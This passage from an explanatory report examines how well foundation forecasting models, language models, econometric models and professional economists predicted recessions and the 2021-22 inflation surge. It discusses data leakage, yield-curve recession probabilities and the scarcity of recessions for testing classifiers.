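Only the employment gains are both large and lasting. MACROCAST's advantage on employment was statistically significant at every horizon, and it cannot come from leaked data. For industrial production, the series closest to the factory index discussed at the start of this report, no model improved on the AR(1) by more than 4%. The unemployment results cannot be compared directly with those of the 2025 study, because it forecast the level of the rate instead of its monthly change.

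Housing provides an indirect check on leakage. Chronos-2 and the newer Moirai model forecast housing better than any other category, with median ratios of 0.76 and 0.79 a year ahead, while MACROCAST reached only 0.92. Carriero and colleagues note that the larger models' advantage could partly reflect their broader training data. Those data may have included the housing slump, but they also contained many more examples of slow cycles, and the models are far larger, so leakage may account for only part of the gap. Across the full set of series, Chronos-2 did not beat MACROCAST, despite any leaked information.

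### When the gains occurred

An average over 25 years can hide that a model beats its benchmark only in crises. Carriero and colleagues therefore calculated MACROCAST's RMSE relative to the AR(1) over trailing twelve-month windows. Its largest gains came around the 2001 recession and especially in 2008–09, when it was much more accurate on employment, unemployment and the federal funds rate. In the mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019, the AR(1) was hard to beat. On industrial production, the two models had similar errors throughout, including in both recessions.

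MACROCAST forecast interest rates substantially less accurately than the AR(1) when the Federal Reserve raised them steadily in 2022–23. It was also less accurate on unemployment from 2022 to 2024. MACROCAST therefore did not always have an advantage in periods of rapid change, and two recessions are too few to establish that its gains in 2001 and 2008–09 would recur.

Carriero and colleagues excluded all forecasts for January to June 2020 so that a few extreme months would not dominate the average. This is a sensible way to compare models over 25 years, but it leaves out the test period's third recession, whose peak and trough are the largest turning points in the sample.

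According to Carriero and colleagues, Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang (2026) compared Chronos-2 with a Bayesian VAR on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD series. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its lead was again largest in crises, when structural breaks made the linear VAR unreliable. The larger lead may therefore reflect the VAR's worse performance as much as any ability of Chronos-2 to predict crises. The comparison used the publicly available version of Chronos-2, whose training data may have included the crises under test. Further training on a short sample of US data made most of its forecasts worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

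Economists hoped for such gains long before foundation models existed. Kock and Teräsvirta (2014), in *Forecasting Performances of Three Automated Modelling Techniques during the Economic Crisis 2007–2009*, tested neural networks on industrial production and unemployment in eleven countries. They chose networks because these can approximate almost any relationship and so might work well in exceptional periods. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, used a large British dataset and concluded that non-linear methods were the most promising during the pandemic, but warned that ordinary trees and forests cannot extrapolate.

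### Smaller errors in a recession, but no warning of it

One model can be much more accurate than another over a year of recession without being any more accurate when the recession begins. Suppose employment grows by 0.2% a month, then shrinks by 0.4% a month for twelve months, with no noise. An AR(1) with a mean of 0.2 and $\phi=0.6$ forecasts growth of 0.2% for the first month of the recession and −0.16% for each of the other eleven. A second model makes the same forecasts for the first three months, then detects the recession and forecasts −0.4% from month 4.

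| Month | Outcome (%) | AR(1) forecast | AR(1) error | Rival's forecast | Rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (recession begins) | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.4 | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.24 |
| 4 to 12 | −0.4 | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 13 (recovery begins) | +0.2 | −0.16 | +0.36 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Over the twelve months of recession, the rival's RMSE is 31% lower. It is no better at the onset, and its whole advantage comes from months when the decline is already well under way. When growth returns in month 13, the rival has the larger error, and including that month cuts its lead to 14%. MACROCAST's actual lead in 2008–09 could have arisen this way, because a trailing twelve-month average combines the months around a peak with those long after it.

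A model that detects a recession in its fourth month is still useful, because the NBER announces peaks with a long delay and the model could help a central bank or finance ministry act sooner. It would be much less useful to a firm deciding in the last month of an expansion whether to build a factory.

A test for early warning would need to separate forecasts by the date the model made them. It would use forecasts made before the peak for months after it, together with all forecasts of a decline that never came. MACROCAST's monthly forecasts at horizons of up to a year would allow this for 2001 and 2008, but its published results by date combine forecasts made before and after each peak. The clearest case of anticipation in these studies is still the housing slump, but the model that anticipated it had trained on data from the years it was forecasting.

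## Back-tests on the inflation surge of 2021-22

US inflation rose sharply in early 2021, after nearly four decades of mostly low and stable inflation. The episode tested whether models could forecast the surge before prices accelerated. It also posed an easier test, which was whether they could forecast that the surge would last once prices were already rising fast.

*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) documents that econometric models, machine-learning methods, professional forecasters and central banks all missed the onset of the surge. They predicted moderate inflation in 2021, but it averaged 6.9%. The surge's persistence was easier to forecast, partly because of how the inflation rate is calculated.

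### Persistence by arithmetic

Year-on-year inflation, like New Zealand's annual growth rates, depends partly on figures already published. It is roughly the sum of the last twelve monthly price changes, so a burst of price rises stays in the figure for a year.

The table applies this to Stevanović's monthly data. The last column gives the December 2021 inflation rate a forecaster would have calculated by assuming that prices rose at 2% a year in every month not yet published.

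| Forecast made in | Latest published month, annual rate | December 2021 inflation, assuming 2% from then on |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| June 2021 | 7.9% | 3.6% |
| September 2021 | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| December 2021 | 10.2% | 6.4% |

The actual figure was 6.9%. By June, simple arithmetic showed that inflation would probably end the year well above 2%, but in March the same calculation gave almost no warning. An AR(1) fitted to the year-on-year rate cannot make this calculation because it uses only the latest rate, so it is an easy benchmark to beat in a test of persistence.

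### How BISTRO works

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, released a foundation model called BISTRO in March 2026. Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues built it from Moirai, an earlier model that forecast macroeconomic series poorly and largely ignored additional variables. In *Introducing BISTRO* (2026), they say they think Moirai had these weaknesses because economic and financial data made up only about 0.1% of its 27 billion training observations.

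They therefore trained Moirai further on 4,925 series from 63 economies, including prices, exchange rates, interest rates and output. Training the same network on the BIS data alone gave weaker results, so Moirai's general training also helped.

BISTRO works with daily data. A monthly figure enters the input on the day it is published and repeats every day until the next one appears. The model processes the days in blocks of 32, or about a month each. During training, Koyuncu and colleagues hid the last 1.5–7% of the blocks in some of the series and adjusted the parameters to make the hidden values as probable as possible.

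### Four forecasts during 2021

*BISTRO* (2026), the article in which the BIS presented the model, compares the model's forecasts of US year-on-year inflation with those of an AR(1) model and the original Moirai. Each model used 240 months of past inflation and no other variables.

- **March 2021:** all three models projected that inflation would converge on 2%.
- **June 2021:** the AR(1) projected a gradual return to the historical average and Moirai an even faster fall. BISTRO projected that high inflation would last.
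- **September 2021:** inflation seemed to have levelled off. The AR(1) and Moirai still projected a decline, and BISTRO projected a shallower one.
- **December 2021:** a second wave had begun, and BISTRO projected rising and persistently high inflation, close to the outcome.

BISTRO missed the onset of the surge, but by June its forecasts reflected that the surge would persist. The AR(1) kept forecasting a return to an outdated average, as the old model did when the mean moved from 2 to 5. BISTRO also missed the second acceleration. Its September forecast was better than its rivals' but still in the wrong direction, as prices rose at an annual rate of 11.5% in October.

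The December forecast was easier than it looks. Prices had risen at annualized rates of only 2.9% in January 2021 and 4.1% in February, and these two months were about to drop out of the year-on-year comparison. Year-on-year inflation would rise in early 2022 if prices rose faster in the new months than in the ones they replaced.

Koyuncu and colleagues also repeated the exercise with month-on-month inflation, which removes the effect of the year-on-year calculation. The AR(1) model and Moirai forecast that inflation would return to between 0.1% and 0.25% a month within a few months, while BISTRO forecast higher rates. BISTRO's advantage in forecasting persistent inflation was therefore not due solely to the year-on-year calculation.

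### Had BISTRO already seen the surge?

Koyuncu and colleagues, who developed BISTRO, acknowledge that its training data included 2021 and 2022, but they argue that it had not memorised the inflation surge. They say the inflation series had no label, never appeared on its own during training and was in monthly rather than year-on-year form. They also argue that a model that had memorised the series would have reproduced the surge perfectly, whereas BISTRO's forecasts in the month-on-month test clearly differed from the actual path.

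This reply rules out an exact copy, but hindsight can also change the probabilities a model assigns. Suppose that after a first jump, inflation either returns to 2% or stays at 7%. A model trained on data up to 2020 might put the chance of persistence at 20%, which gives a mean forecast of 3%. A model also trained on many countries' data from 2021–22 might put it at 60%, which gives 5%. Hindsight has brought the second model's forecast much closer to 7% without any copying.

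BISTRO could easily have learned in this way, since its data included 1,130 series of prices and earnings from around the world. TimesFM's apparent foresight about US housing may have the same source. Comparing BISTRO with Moirai can't show whether this happened, because the extra training gave BISTRO both general knowledge of economic data and examples of this surge. A cleaner test would repeat the training without data from 2021–22 and then make the same four forecasts.

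The failure in March is more informative, because the model had trained on the surge and still did not predict it from the inflation figures available that month. This suggests that those figures contained little warning.

### The years left out of training

Koyuncu and colleagues also tested BISTRO on 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24, which they had left out of its training. The table shows the RMSE of inflation forecasts relative to an AR(1), with BISTRO first and Moirai second. The regional rows average over countries and test periods, and the last two rows come from the results for individual countries.

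| BISTRO / Moirai | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.02 / 1.14 | 0.95 / 1.24 | 0.80 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 1.35 |
| Euro area | 1.07 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 1.69 |
| Other advanced economies | 1.16 / 1.05 | 1.05 / 1.11 | 0.97 / 1.22 | 0.81 / 1.10 |
| Emerging economies | 1.01 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.85 |
| United Kingdom | 1.37 / 1.16 | 1.19 / 1.22 | 1.00 / 1.32 | 1.35 / 2.20 |
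| New Zealand | 1.29 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.03 | 0.86 / 1.29 | 0.83 / 2.92 |

BISTRO did not beat the AR(1) one month ahead in any region, but it usually did at longer horizons. Its error for the US at twelve months was especially low, at less than half the AR(1)'s. In emerging economies, the original Moirai had a lower average error than BISTRO at every horizon.

The *BISTRO* article attributes part of the weaker result for other advanced economies to quite large errors for the United Kingdom and New Zealand in 2023–24. New Zealand's average ratio at twelve months is still 0.83, so an average over test periods can hide a period with large errors.

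The published figures are also inconsistent in places. The one-month ratio for the United States is 1.02 in the regional results but 1.24 in the country results. The twelve-month average of 0.81 for other advanced economies is hard to reconcile with ratios of 3.87 for Sweden, 1.71 for Australia and 1.35 for the United Kingdom. Across all countries, the twelve-month average is 1.03 for BISTRO and 1.69 for Moirai, so training on economic data seems to have removed many of Moirai's worst errors without making year-ahead inflation forecasts generally better than those of an AR(1).

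The gains were larger for other variables. Three months ahead, BISTRO's average error for unemployment was 28% lower than the AR(1)'s, while Moirai's was only 2% lower. One quarter ahead, BISTRO's GDP error was 21% lower on average, although for US GDP it was 31% higher.

None of the four test periods contains a US recession. Only 2023–24 followed an unusual bout of inflation, and by then US inflation was falling. These results support BISTRO as a general forecaster, but they don't test again whether it can anticipate a surge.

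### Chronos-2 and German consumer prices

In *Chronos-2* (2026), Ansari, Shchur and colleagues tested whether related price series improve inflation forecasts. They split the German consumer price index into 110 product groups and forecast each one three and twelve months ahead, in yearly test periods from 2021 to 2025. The comparison models included standard statistical methods (automatically chosen ARIMA and exponential-smoothing models) and a Bayesian VAR.

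Chronos-2 did about as well as the standard statistical methods when it forecast each product group on its own. It did better when it forecast related groups together, such as all the items under food and non-alcoholic drinks. Its errors were then lower than those of the best statistical method in most cases, and the difference was statistically significant at both horizons ($p<0.001$).

Leakage is less of a concern here than with BISTRO. The real series in Chronos-2's training data come mainly from energy, transport, weather and computing. The main economic data come from the M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018, before the surge.

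The significance test may still overstate how certain the result is. The 550 combinations of product group and year all come from one country and the same five years, so a single shock could affect most of the errors in a year. The published errors also pool all five years, although only the first could test forecasts of the onset. The model shared information only within each broad category, so a jump in household energy prices could not improve its forecasts for food.

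### Language models asked to forget the future

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) tested PaLM, a large language model from Google that has since been superseded. They told the model to assume that it was a given date between 2019 and early 2023, to use only information available then, and to forecast inflation for the current quarter and the next four. They repeated each request many times because the answers varied, then compared the forecasts with those from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists.

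PaLM had a lower mean squared error than the survey in most years and at almost all horizons. The *BISTRO* article describes PaLM's accuracy as comparable to that of an AR(1), but the original study mainly compares PaLM with the survey.

Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici call the forecasts "in-sample" because the model had trained on text written after the dates from which it was asked to forecast. As a check, they asked it to pretend that it was 1 January 2020 and say whether Queen Elizabeth II was alive. It correctly answered yes. This shows that the model could follow the instruction for a fact with a clear date, but its general sense of how inflation behaves isn't tied to a date, so it could not use dates to exclude what it had learned later.

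PaLM's forecasts also returned to 2% more slowly than the survey's. Because inflation stayed far above 2% in this period, a slower return would have made the errors smaller whether or not the model represented the causes of that persistence.

Even with this advantage, PaLM missed the start of the surge in a sample response that Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici print. Asked to assume the date was 15 May 2020, it forecast that inflation would rise steadily from 0.6% to 2.2% by the second quarter of 2021. The actual rate in that quarter was almost 5%. One response is weak evidence about the model, but this error resembles BISTRO's failure in March 2021.

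Stevanović tried to cancel out the effect of hindsight by asking Claude and ChatGPT to forecast as an experienced economist and as a young one, then studying the difference between the two forecasts. If knowledge of the surge raises both forecasts equally, it does not affect the difference. The experienced persona forecast higher inflation at the early dates, and the gap narrowed as more data arrived. But hindsight may not raise both forecasts equally, since text written after 2021 could have taught the models that people who remembered the 1970s had been more worried.

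### A neural network and the fall in inflation

Binner, Kelly and Tepper (2025) report in *Professional Forecasters vs. Shallow Neural Network Ensembles* that their networks detected turning points in US inflation earlier than the Survey of Professional Forecasters did. They make this claim about inflation's return towards its target, not about the surge.

The researchers trained recurrent networks on data from January 1970 to December 2022 and made a single set of forecasts for the following 16 months. They used three sets of inputs and trained five networks for each horizon. The table compares the networks' errors with the survey's.

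| Forecast | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Past inflation, price level and a short-term interest rate | 0.472 |
| The same, plus growth in a broad measure of money | 0.637 |
| The same, plus growth in two measures of money | 0.627 |
| Average of the three | 0.395 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.580 |

Adding money growth raised the error by about a third. Averaging the three forecasts gave the best result, with an error 32% below the survey's, presumably because some of their mistakes cancelled out.

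The evidence for early detection is weaker. US inflation had peaked at 9.1% in June 2022, six months before the forecast date, so the networks' data already included the turn. The networks forecast that inflation would be near its target by May 2024, while the survey forecast that it would be there in October. Official figures show consumer-price inflation of 3.3% in May 2024 and 2.6% in October, so the survey's later date was closer to what happened.

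The lower RMSE is compatible with this. Binner and colleagues say in one place that the evaluation period runs from January to December 2023, and in others that it extends to April or May 2024. If the scores cover only 2023, they leave out the month that the turning-point claim depends on. Either way, all the errors come from forecasts made on one date, so the networks may simply have forecast a faster fall in a year when inflation happened to fall fast.

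### Would more inputs have revealed the onset?

In early 2021, past inflation gave little warning of the coming surge. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) compares forecasts based only on past inflation with forecasts that also use macroeconomic data. Twelve months ahead, neither predicted the rise of 2021–22. The forecast with macroeconomic data stayed flat throughout the surge, and the simpler forecast's mean absolute error after 2020 was 9.9% lower than that of the forecast with more data.

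The extra data helped much more at horizons of 21 to 24 months, reducing errors by 29–42%. At these horizons, the simpler forecast badly overshot in 2023–24, and the one with more data did not. This may be weak evidence about turning points, because a forecast that hardly reacts to a surge will miss its rise but look accurate once inflation has come back down. The extra data did not improve forecasts in stable times.

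*A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (Goulet Coulombe, 2022) offers a more promising result. A Phillips curve relates inflation to expected inflation and to the output gap, which measures how far the economy is running above or below its capacity. Neither expected inflation nor the output gap can be observed directly, so the paper's neural network has separate parts that estimate each one from data, then combines the estimates into an inflation forecast.

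The network captured the 2021 upswing in data not used to fit it. It attributed the rise first to a sudden jump in the expectations component and then to a strongly positive output gap that began in late 2020. That output gap reading would have been an early warning if a forecaster had calculated it in late 2020. However, the first draft of the study is dated 31 October 2021, when the surge was well under way, and knowledge of the surge could have influenced the network's design.

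Stevanović came closest to the actual figure with a much simpler method. He fitted an ARMA(1,1), a linear model that uses the latest value and error, to all US inflation data up to December 2020, and its forecast for 2021 stayed at around 3.5%. The same model fitted only to 1973–80 followed the surge far more closely. Adding the model's forecast errors from 1978–79 to the original forecast gave an average of 6.83% for the year, compared with the actual 6.93%.

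He concludes that the choice of historical data mattered more than the sophistication of the model. An experiment with BISTRO suggests the same. Koyuncu and colleagues gave it the actual path of inflation and asked it to forecast the US policy interest rate. It forecast rates near zero when it had data from only the previous 12 years, a period of mostly very low rates, but a sharp rise when the data went back to 1986.

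It is easier to choose the right historical comparison in hindsight. Stevanović argues that forecasters could have made the comparison with the 1970s at the time, because by December 2020 supply chains were under unprecedented pressure, commodity prices were rising and monetary policy was loose. He also got similar results with a version that weights past months by how closely their oil-price growth matched the present. But a test on 2021 alone doesn't show whether the method would have raised false alarms in other periods of rising commodity prices.

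No model in these studies demonstrably predicted the onset of the surge. The two that came closest, the neural Phillips curve and the model fitted to the 1970s, both date from after the surge began. Training on economic data led a foundation model to forecast persistent inflation sooner, although some of that gain may come from hindsight. Adding related prices improved the German forecasts, adding money growth made the American ones worse, and adding broad macroeconomic data helped mainly after the surge had passed.

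## Forecasts issued before the event: economists and recession models

Hindsight can enter a back-test through the training data, the revised figures or the researcher's choice of model. A forecast published before the event avoids all three problems. The long public record of such forecasts by economists shows that they miss turning points too, as learned forecasters do.

### The American record

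In *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, Zarnowitz (1992) found that economists' forecasts were quite good on average. Between 1977 and 1984, their forecasts of the next year's growth in inflation-adjusted US output had a mean absolute error of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 3.2 points for a rule that predicted the average growth of the previous four years.

The table covers year-ahead forecasts from five widely used sources between 1971 and early 1985. The forecasts look much worse in recessions. A positive average error means the forecasts were too high.

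| | Mean absolute error, expansions | Mean absolute error, recessions | Average error, expansions | Average error, recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1.2 | 3.0 | −0.4 | +2.9 |
| Inflation | 1.1 | 2.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.1 | −1.0 |

For output growth in recessions, the two measures are almost equal, so nearly all the error came from forecasts that were too high. Even ideal forecasts look biased when only recessions are counted, and the sample has only 12 quarters, from three recessions.

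Zarnowitz found that large errors cluster around turning points, especially peaks. Predicting that a recovery will continue for some months is fairly safe once the recession has clearly ended, but predicting when a long expansion will end is much harder. He concluded that forecasters rely heavily on existing trends. As a result, they usually get the direction roughly right, but they miss the turns and underestimate both recessions and recoveries.

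An early comparison of economists with a fitted model began in 1980, when the economist Robert Litterman started issuing monthly forecasts from a Bayesian VAR. Up to early 1985, a period with two recessions, the model's RMSE for output growth was 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 to 3.0 for three commercial forecasting firms. Its inflation forecasts were much worse than the firms', with an RMSE of 3.3 points against 1.8 to 2.0. These averages do not show whether the model anticipated either recession. The model overestimated growth in 1985, forecasting 3.7% when the outcome was 2.9%.

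### 153 recessions in 63 countries

Studies of many countries include far more recessions. Loungani (2000), in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts*, examined forecasts for 1989–98 and called their record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished".

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, extended the work to 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They used the average forecast from Consensus Economics, a regular survey of private forecasters, and defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell. Recessions made up 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or about 12%.

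| Forecast made in | Recessions forecast | Recessions missed | False alarms | Average overprediction in recession years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 139 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 69 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 35 | 33 | 0.4 |

The forecasters predicted 3% of recessions in April of the year before, and more than half of their few recession forecasts were false alarms. In October of the recession year, they still expected growth for 35 of the recessions.

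The five recessions that were forecast earliest all came in 2008–14. The April forecasts missed all 70 recessions before then, and the October forecasts predicted only one. Some of the later successes may not have been turning points. Greek output, for example, fell every year from 2008 to 2013.

The 153 recessions are also far from independent, since 40 of them occurred in 2009 alone. Ahir and Loungani's *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* separately counts 62 recessions in 2008–09, none of which the consensus had predicted by September of the year before. A year later, when the crisis was already evident, forecasters predicted eight recessions for 2010 and were right about three.

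Official forecasters did no better. In the study by An and colleagues, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) missed 147 of the 153 recessions in its April forecasts for the following year, and its errors correlated with those of private forecasters at more than 0.9. Central bankers have also failed to recognise recessions that had already begun. Ahir and Loungani recall that in late August 1990, a month into a US recession, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told colleagues that anyone who thought one had started was "reasonably certain to be wrong".

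Forecasters have not done much better with more recent shocks. Professional forecasters and central banks missed the onset of the 2021 inflation surge, as Stevanović documents. The Covid-19 recession began with a pandemic that no one could have foreseen from 2019 economic data. In April 2025, many economists feared a recession that did not come, and by November 2026 *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026) described the US economy as booming.

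### How forecasts change as a recession approaches

In January 2008, the consensus forecast for US growth in 2009 was about 3%. Over the next two years it fell to about −3%, close to the outcome. An and colleagues found this pattern across countries. Forecasts for recession years began to fall below their usual path around the middle of the previous year. By October of that year, forecasters had lowered them in 134 of the 153 cases, but by much too little.

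Even an ideal forecaster would lower its forecasts gradually, which can look like stubbornness. In the economy that grows by 2.5% or −2%, suppose the evidence raises the probability of recession from 5% to 20%, then to 60%, and finally to 100%. The mean forecast falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, −0.2% and −2%. In years when a recession occurs, most revisions will be downward, because the evidence eventually pointed that way.

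A better test of slow revision uses all years, including those in which the danger passed. If forecasters use new information fully, one revision should not help predict the next. An and colleagues therefore fitted

$$\text{revision}_{\text{Apr}\to\text{Oct}}=\alpha+\beta\,\text{revision}_{\text{Oct}\to\text{Apr}}+\text{error},$$

where both revisions concern growth in the same year. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.35 for private forecasts and 0.21 for the IMF's. A private forecast that fell by 1 point over the winter therefore tended to fall by roughly another third of a point by October. In recession years, the private estimate was only about 0.09, which is not statistically different from zero.

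Forecasters do revise too slowly, but the effect is too small to explain most of the failure. Forecasts for recession years fell by about 1.0 point between April and October of the year before. If the coefficient of 0.35 also applied at that stage, forecasters who made full use of the news would have lowered them by roughly another 0.4 points, but the October forecasts were 4.8 points too high.

### Why economists miss recessions

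An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack the information to predict a recession, lack the incentive to announce one, or revise their views too slowly. All three explanations can be partly true.

Missing information is the most broadly supported explanation for why forecasters miss turning points. Zarnowitz argues that an economy becomes vulnerable late in an expansion, as costs rise and shortages appear, and that a shock it would once have absorbed can tip it into recession. A forecaster may see the vulnerability without knowing when a shock will arrive. The data also describe the present better than the future. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that news about the unemployment rate is particularly important when forecasters revise their short-term forecasts of output growth.

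Learned forecasters have the same limit. BISTRO missed the onset of the inflation surge in March 2021, even though concern for reputation could not have influenced its forecast. A network can process more series than a person can, but this helps only if the series contain a warning.

Incentives could make forecasters keep quiet about risks they see. Suppose a false alarm damages a forecaster's career five times as much as a missed recession. To protect her career, she should announce a recession only when its probability exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. At a 60% risk, she would still publicly forecast growth.

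To investigate why forecasters miss recessions, An and colleagues also looked at booms, which they defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above a country's average. Forecasters underestimated growth in booms too, and their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of the boom year. Fear of wrongly announcing a recession cannot explain that, so An and colleagues think the results somewhat support the explanation that forecasters lacked information. But forecasters could also make both errors because they want to stay near the consensus, or because a mean forecast ordinarily varies less than actual growth.

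A loss function that penalises false alarms more than misses can make a learned forecaster less likely to predict a recession, just as career concerns can for an economist. The developer's incentives also matter, because a team that chooses between models by their average error over mostly calm years may reject one that gives early warnings but also some false alarms.

Forecasters may revise slowly because people can be reluctant to absorb bad news all at once. Neglect doesn't seem to be the cause, because individual forecasters update often. An average of many forecasts can also adjust slowly even if every forecaster is rational. When each forecaster sees a different noisy signal, each is right to discount it somewhat. Averaging the forecasts cancels most of the noise but leaves the discount, so the average adjusts too little.

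A network can adapt slowly, even without attachment to its last forecast, if it uses a long window or has learned to predict a return to an outdated average. Researchers could test for this by saving its successive forecasts for the same date and running the same regression on the revisions.

### Turning the yield curve into a recession probability

The mean forecast of growth rarely shows a recession in advance, so some economists forecast the probability of a recession instead. The best-known method uses the yield curve, which shows the interest rates on government bonds of different maturities. Long-term rates are normally higher than short-term ones. The curve is inverted when short-term rates are higher.

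Estrella and Trubin's 2006 Federal Reserve Bank of New York article, *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator*, gives two reasons why an inversion might precede a recession. When a central bank raises short-term rates to fight inflation, it slows the economy and flattens the curve. Investors who expect a slowdown also expect the central bank to cut rates later, which lowers long-term rates today.

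Their model is a probit equation, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{recession in month } t+12)=\Phi(\alpha+\beta s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the ten-year Treasury rate minus the three-month rate, averaged over month $t$, and $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. The model estimates the probability that the economy will be in recession twelve months later, not the probability that a recession will begin within the next twelve months.

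The New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) uses $\alpha=-0.5333$ and $\beta=-0.6330$, estimated on data from 1959 to 2009. In July 2026, the spread was 0.7822 percentage points, so

$$\Phi(-0.5333-0.6330\times0.7822)=\Phi(-1.028)\approx0.152.$$

The model therefore put the probability of a recession in July 2027 at 15.2%. The same coefficients give the following probabilities for other spreads:

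| Spread (points) | Number inside $\Phi$ | Probability of recession |
|---|---|---|
| +2.00 | −1.80 | 3.6% |
| +0.78 | −1.03 | 15.2% |
| 0 | −0.53 | 29.7% |
| −1.00 | +0.10 | 54.0% |
| −1.71 | +0.55 | 70.9% |

A slight inversion of the yield curve implies a recession probability of only about 30%. Recession becomes more likely than not when the short-term rate is at least 0.84 percentage points above the long-term rate.

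### Successes and a false alarm

Estrella and Trubin report that the yield curve inverted before all six US recessions between 1968 and 2006. The monthly average spread was negative in at least three of the twelve months before each recession, and it gave no false signals. Daily figures were less reliable, since the spread was negative on 100 days in months when the average was not.

Those six successes mostly show that the equation fits the data Estrella and Trubin used to estimate it, which included the recessions. They also chose the ten-year and three-month rates partly because this pair had worked well before. The later record is a stricter test, but it contains very few recessions.

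In July 2006, the yield spread was 0.01 points and the model gave a 27% chance of recession a year later. The yield curve successfully signaled the recession that followed the December 2007 peak. The New York Fed's *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025) shows, using a similar spread, that the curve inverted before that recession.

The yield curve inverted again from May to early October 2019, according to *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve*, and the economy peaked in February 2020. The timing fits, but bond investors could not have foreseen the pandemic. A recession may have been coming anyway, or the match may have been luck.

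The next inversion began in late 2022. Benzinga reported that the New York Fed's recession probability reached 70.85% in May 2023, the highest since 1982, with the ten-year rate more than 1.7 points below the three-month rate. No recession followed, but a 71% probability leaves a 29% chance of no recession, so one case does not refute the model. Anyone who treated the inversion as a firm prediction, however, was wrong.

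Other models produced lower recession probabilities. Econbrowser's *Recession Probabilities in Light of the Ever-Receding Recession* compared the plain spread model with two alternatives, neither of which put the probability above 50%. One adjusted the long-term rate for the term premium, the extra return investors require for holding long bonds. A low premium can help invert the yield curve even if investors do not expect a recession. Econbrowser made this comparison after much of the danger period had passed, so it offers a possible explanation rather than a competing forecast made in advance.

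The New York Fed article also estimated the uncertainty in these probabilities by reshuffling blocks of past interest-rate data into 999 alternative histories and re-estimating the model on each one. In April 2025, the estimated chance of a recession starting within a year was 51%, with a 68% confidence interval from 39% to 64%. A version that also accounted for whether the short-term rate was above its recent average gave 75%, down from 83% about eighteen months earlier. That version had given a strong warning for a long time, but the US economy was still growing in late 2026.

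The relationship between the yield spread and growth may have changed. The Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth* warns that international capital flows and inflation expectations may affect the spread differently today than in earlier decades. If so, coefficients estimated on data from those decades are out of date, like the old mean in the earlier example of a structural break.

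### Machine-learning classifiers and the shortage of recessions

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here months that precede a recession and months that do not. The probit model is a simple classifier with a single input and a curve of fixed shape. A random forest or neural network can use a hundred indicators and learn, for example, that an inverted yield curve matters only when credit is tight.

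Recession models have few recessions to learn from. According to the New York Fed article, the United States has had twelve since the Second World War, and detailed interest-rate data since 1972 cover only seven. The dataset is much smaller than its hundreds of monthly observations suggest, because the months before a given recession are all observations of the same event.

With so few events, useless indicators can easily look good. Suppose a researcher has 120 independent indicators, each of which gives a warning half the time at random. The chance that a given indicator gave a warning before all seven recessions is 1 in 128, but the chance that at least one of the 120 did is about 61%. That indicator would also give many false warnings. A flexible classifier could combine it with others to remove most of the false warnings in the training data, but they would return in new data.

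If a researcher assigns months to the training and test sets at random, parts of the same recession will appear in both, and the classifier can score well by recognising a recession it has already seen. Withholding whole recessions avoids this, but the classifier should also train only on data from before each test date. The score should exclude months when a recession is already under way.

Even a good classifier will raise many false alarms, because recessions are rare. Suppose a recession follows 12% of months, and a classifier gives a warning in 80% of those months and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 months, it will give 96 correct warnings and 88 false ones, so only 52% of its warnings will be right. Zarnowitz found a similar problem with traditional leading indicators, such as new orders for equipment. These indicators rarely missed a turn, but their main practical weakness was false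 signals.

### What a live record would need

Publishing a learned forecaster's predictions in advance creates a record free of leakage, but today's models are too new to have been tested this way in a US recession. The NBER's latest dated recession ended in April 2020. BISTRO appeared in March 2026, so even a record begun that day would cover less than a year and include no recession. Such a record could help assess how well a model forecasts in ordinary conditions, but not whether it anticipates a peak.

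At the post-war rate of one US recession every 64 months, it would take about 27 years to observe five. Developers also replace language models so often that a record that long would combine results from many different models.

Forecasting many countries would build a record more quickly. Among the 63 countries in the study by An and colleagues, an average of almost seven were in recession each year, although the recessions came in clusters. To be useful, the record would need to preserve each forecast's date, model version, data vintage and full range of probabilities, including for countries that had no recession.

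Human and statistical forecasts are already available for comparison. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) reports that forecasters expect continued US growth and see a low probability of contraction. The macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) most often expect the next recession to begin in 2029 or later, and they think a collapse in AI-related spending is its most likely cause.
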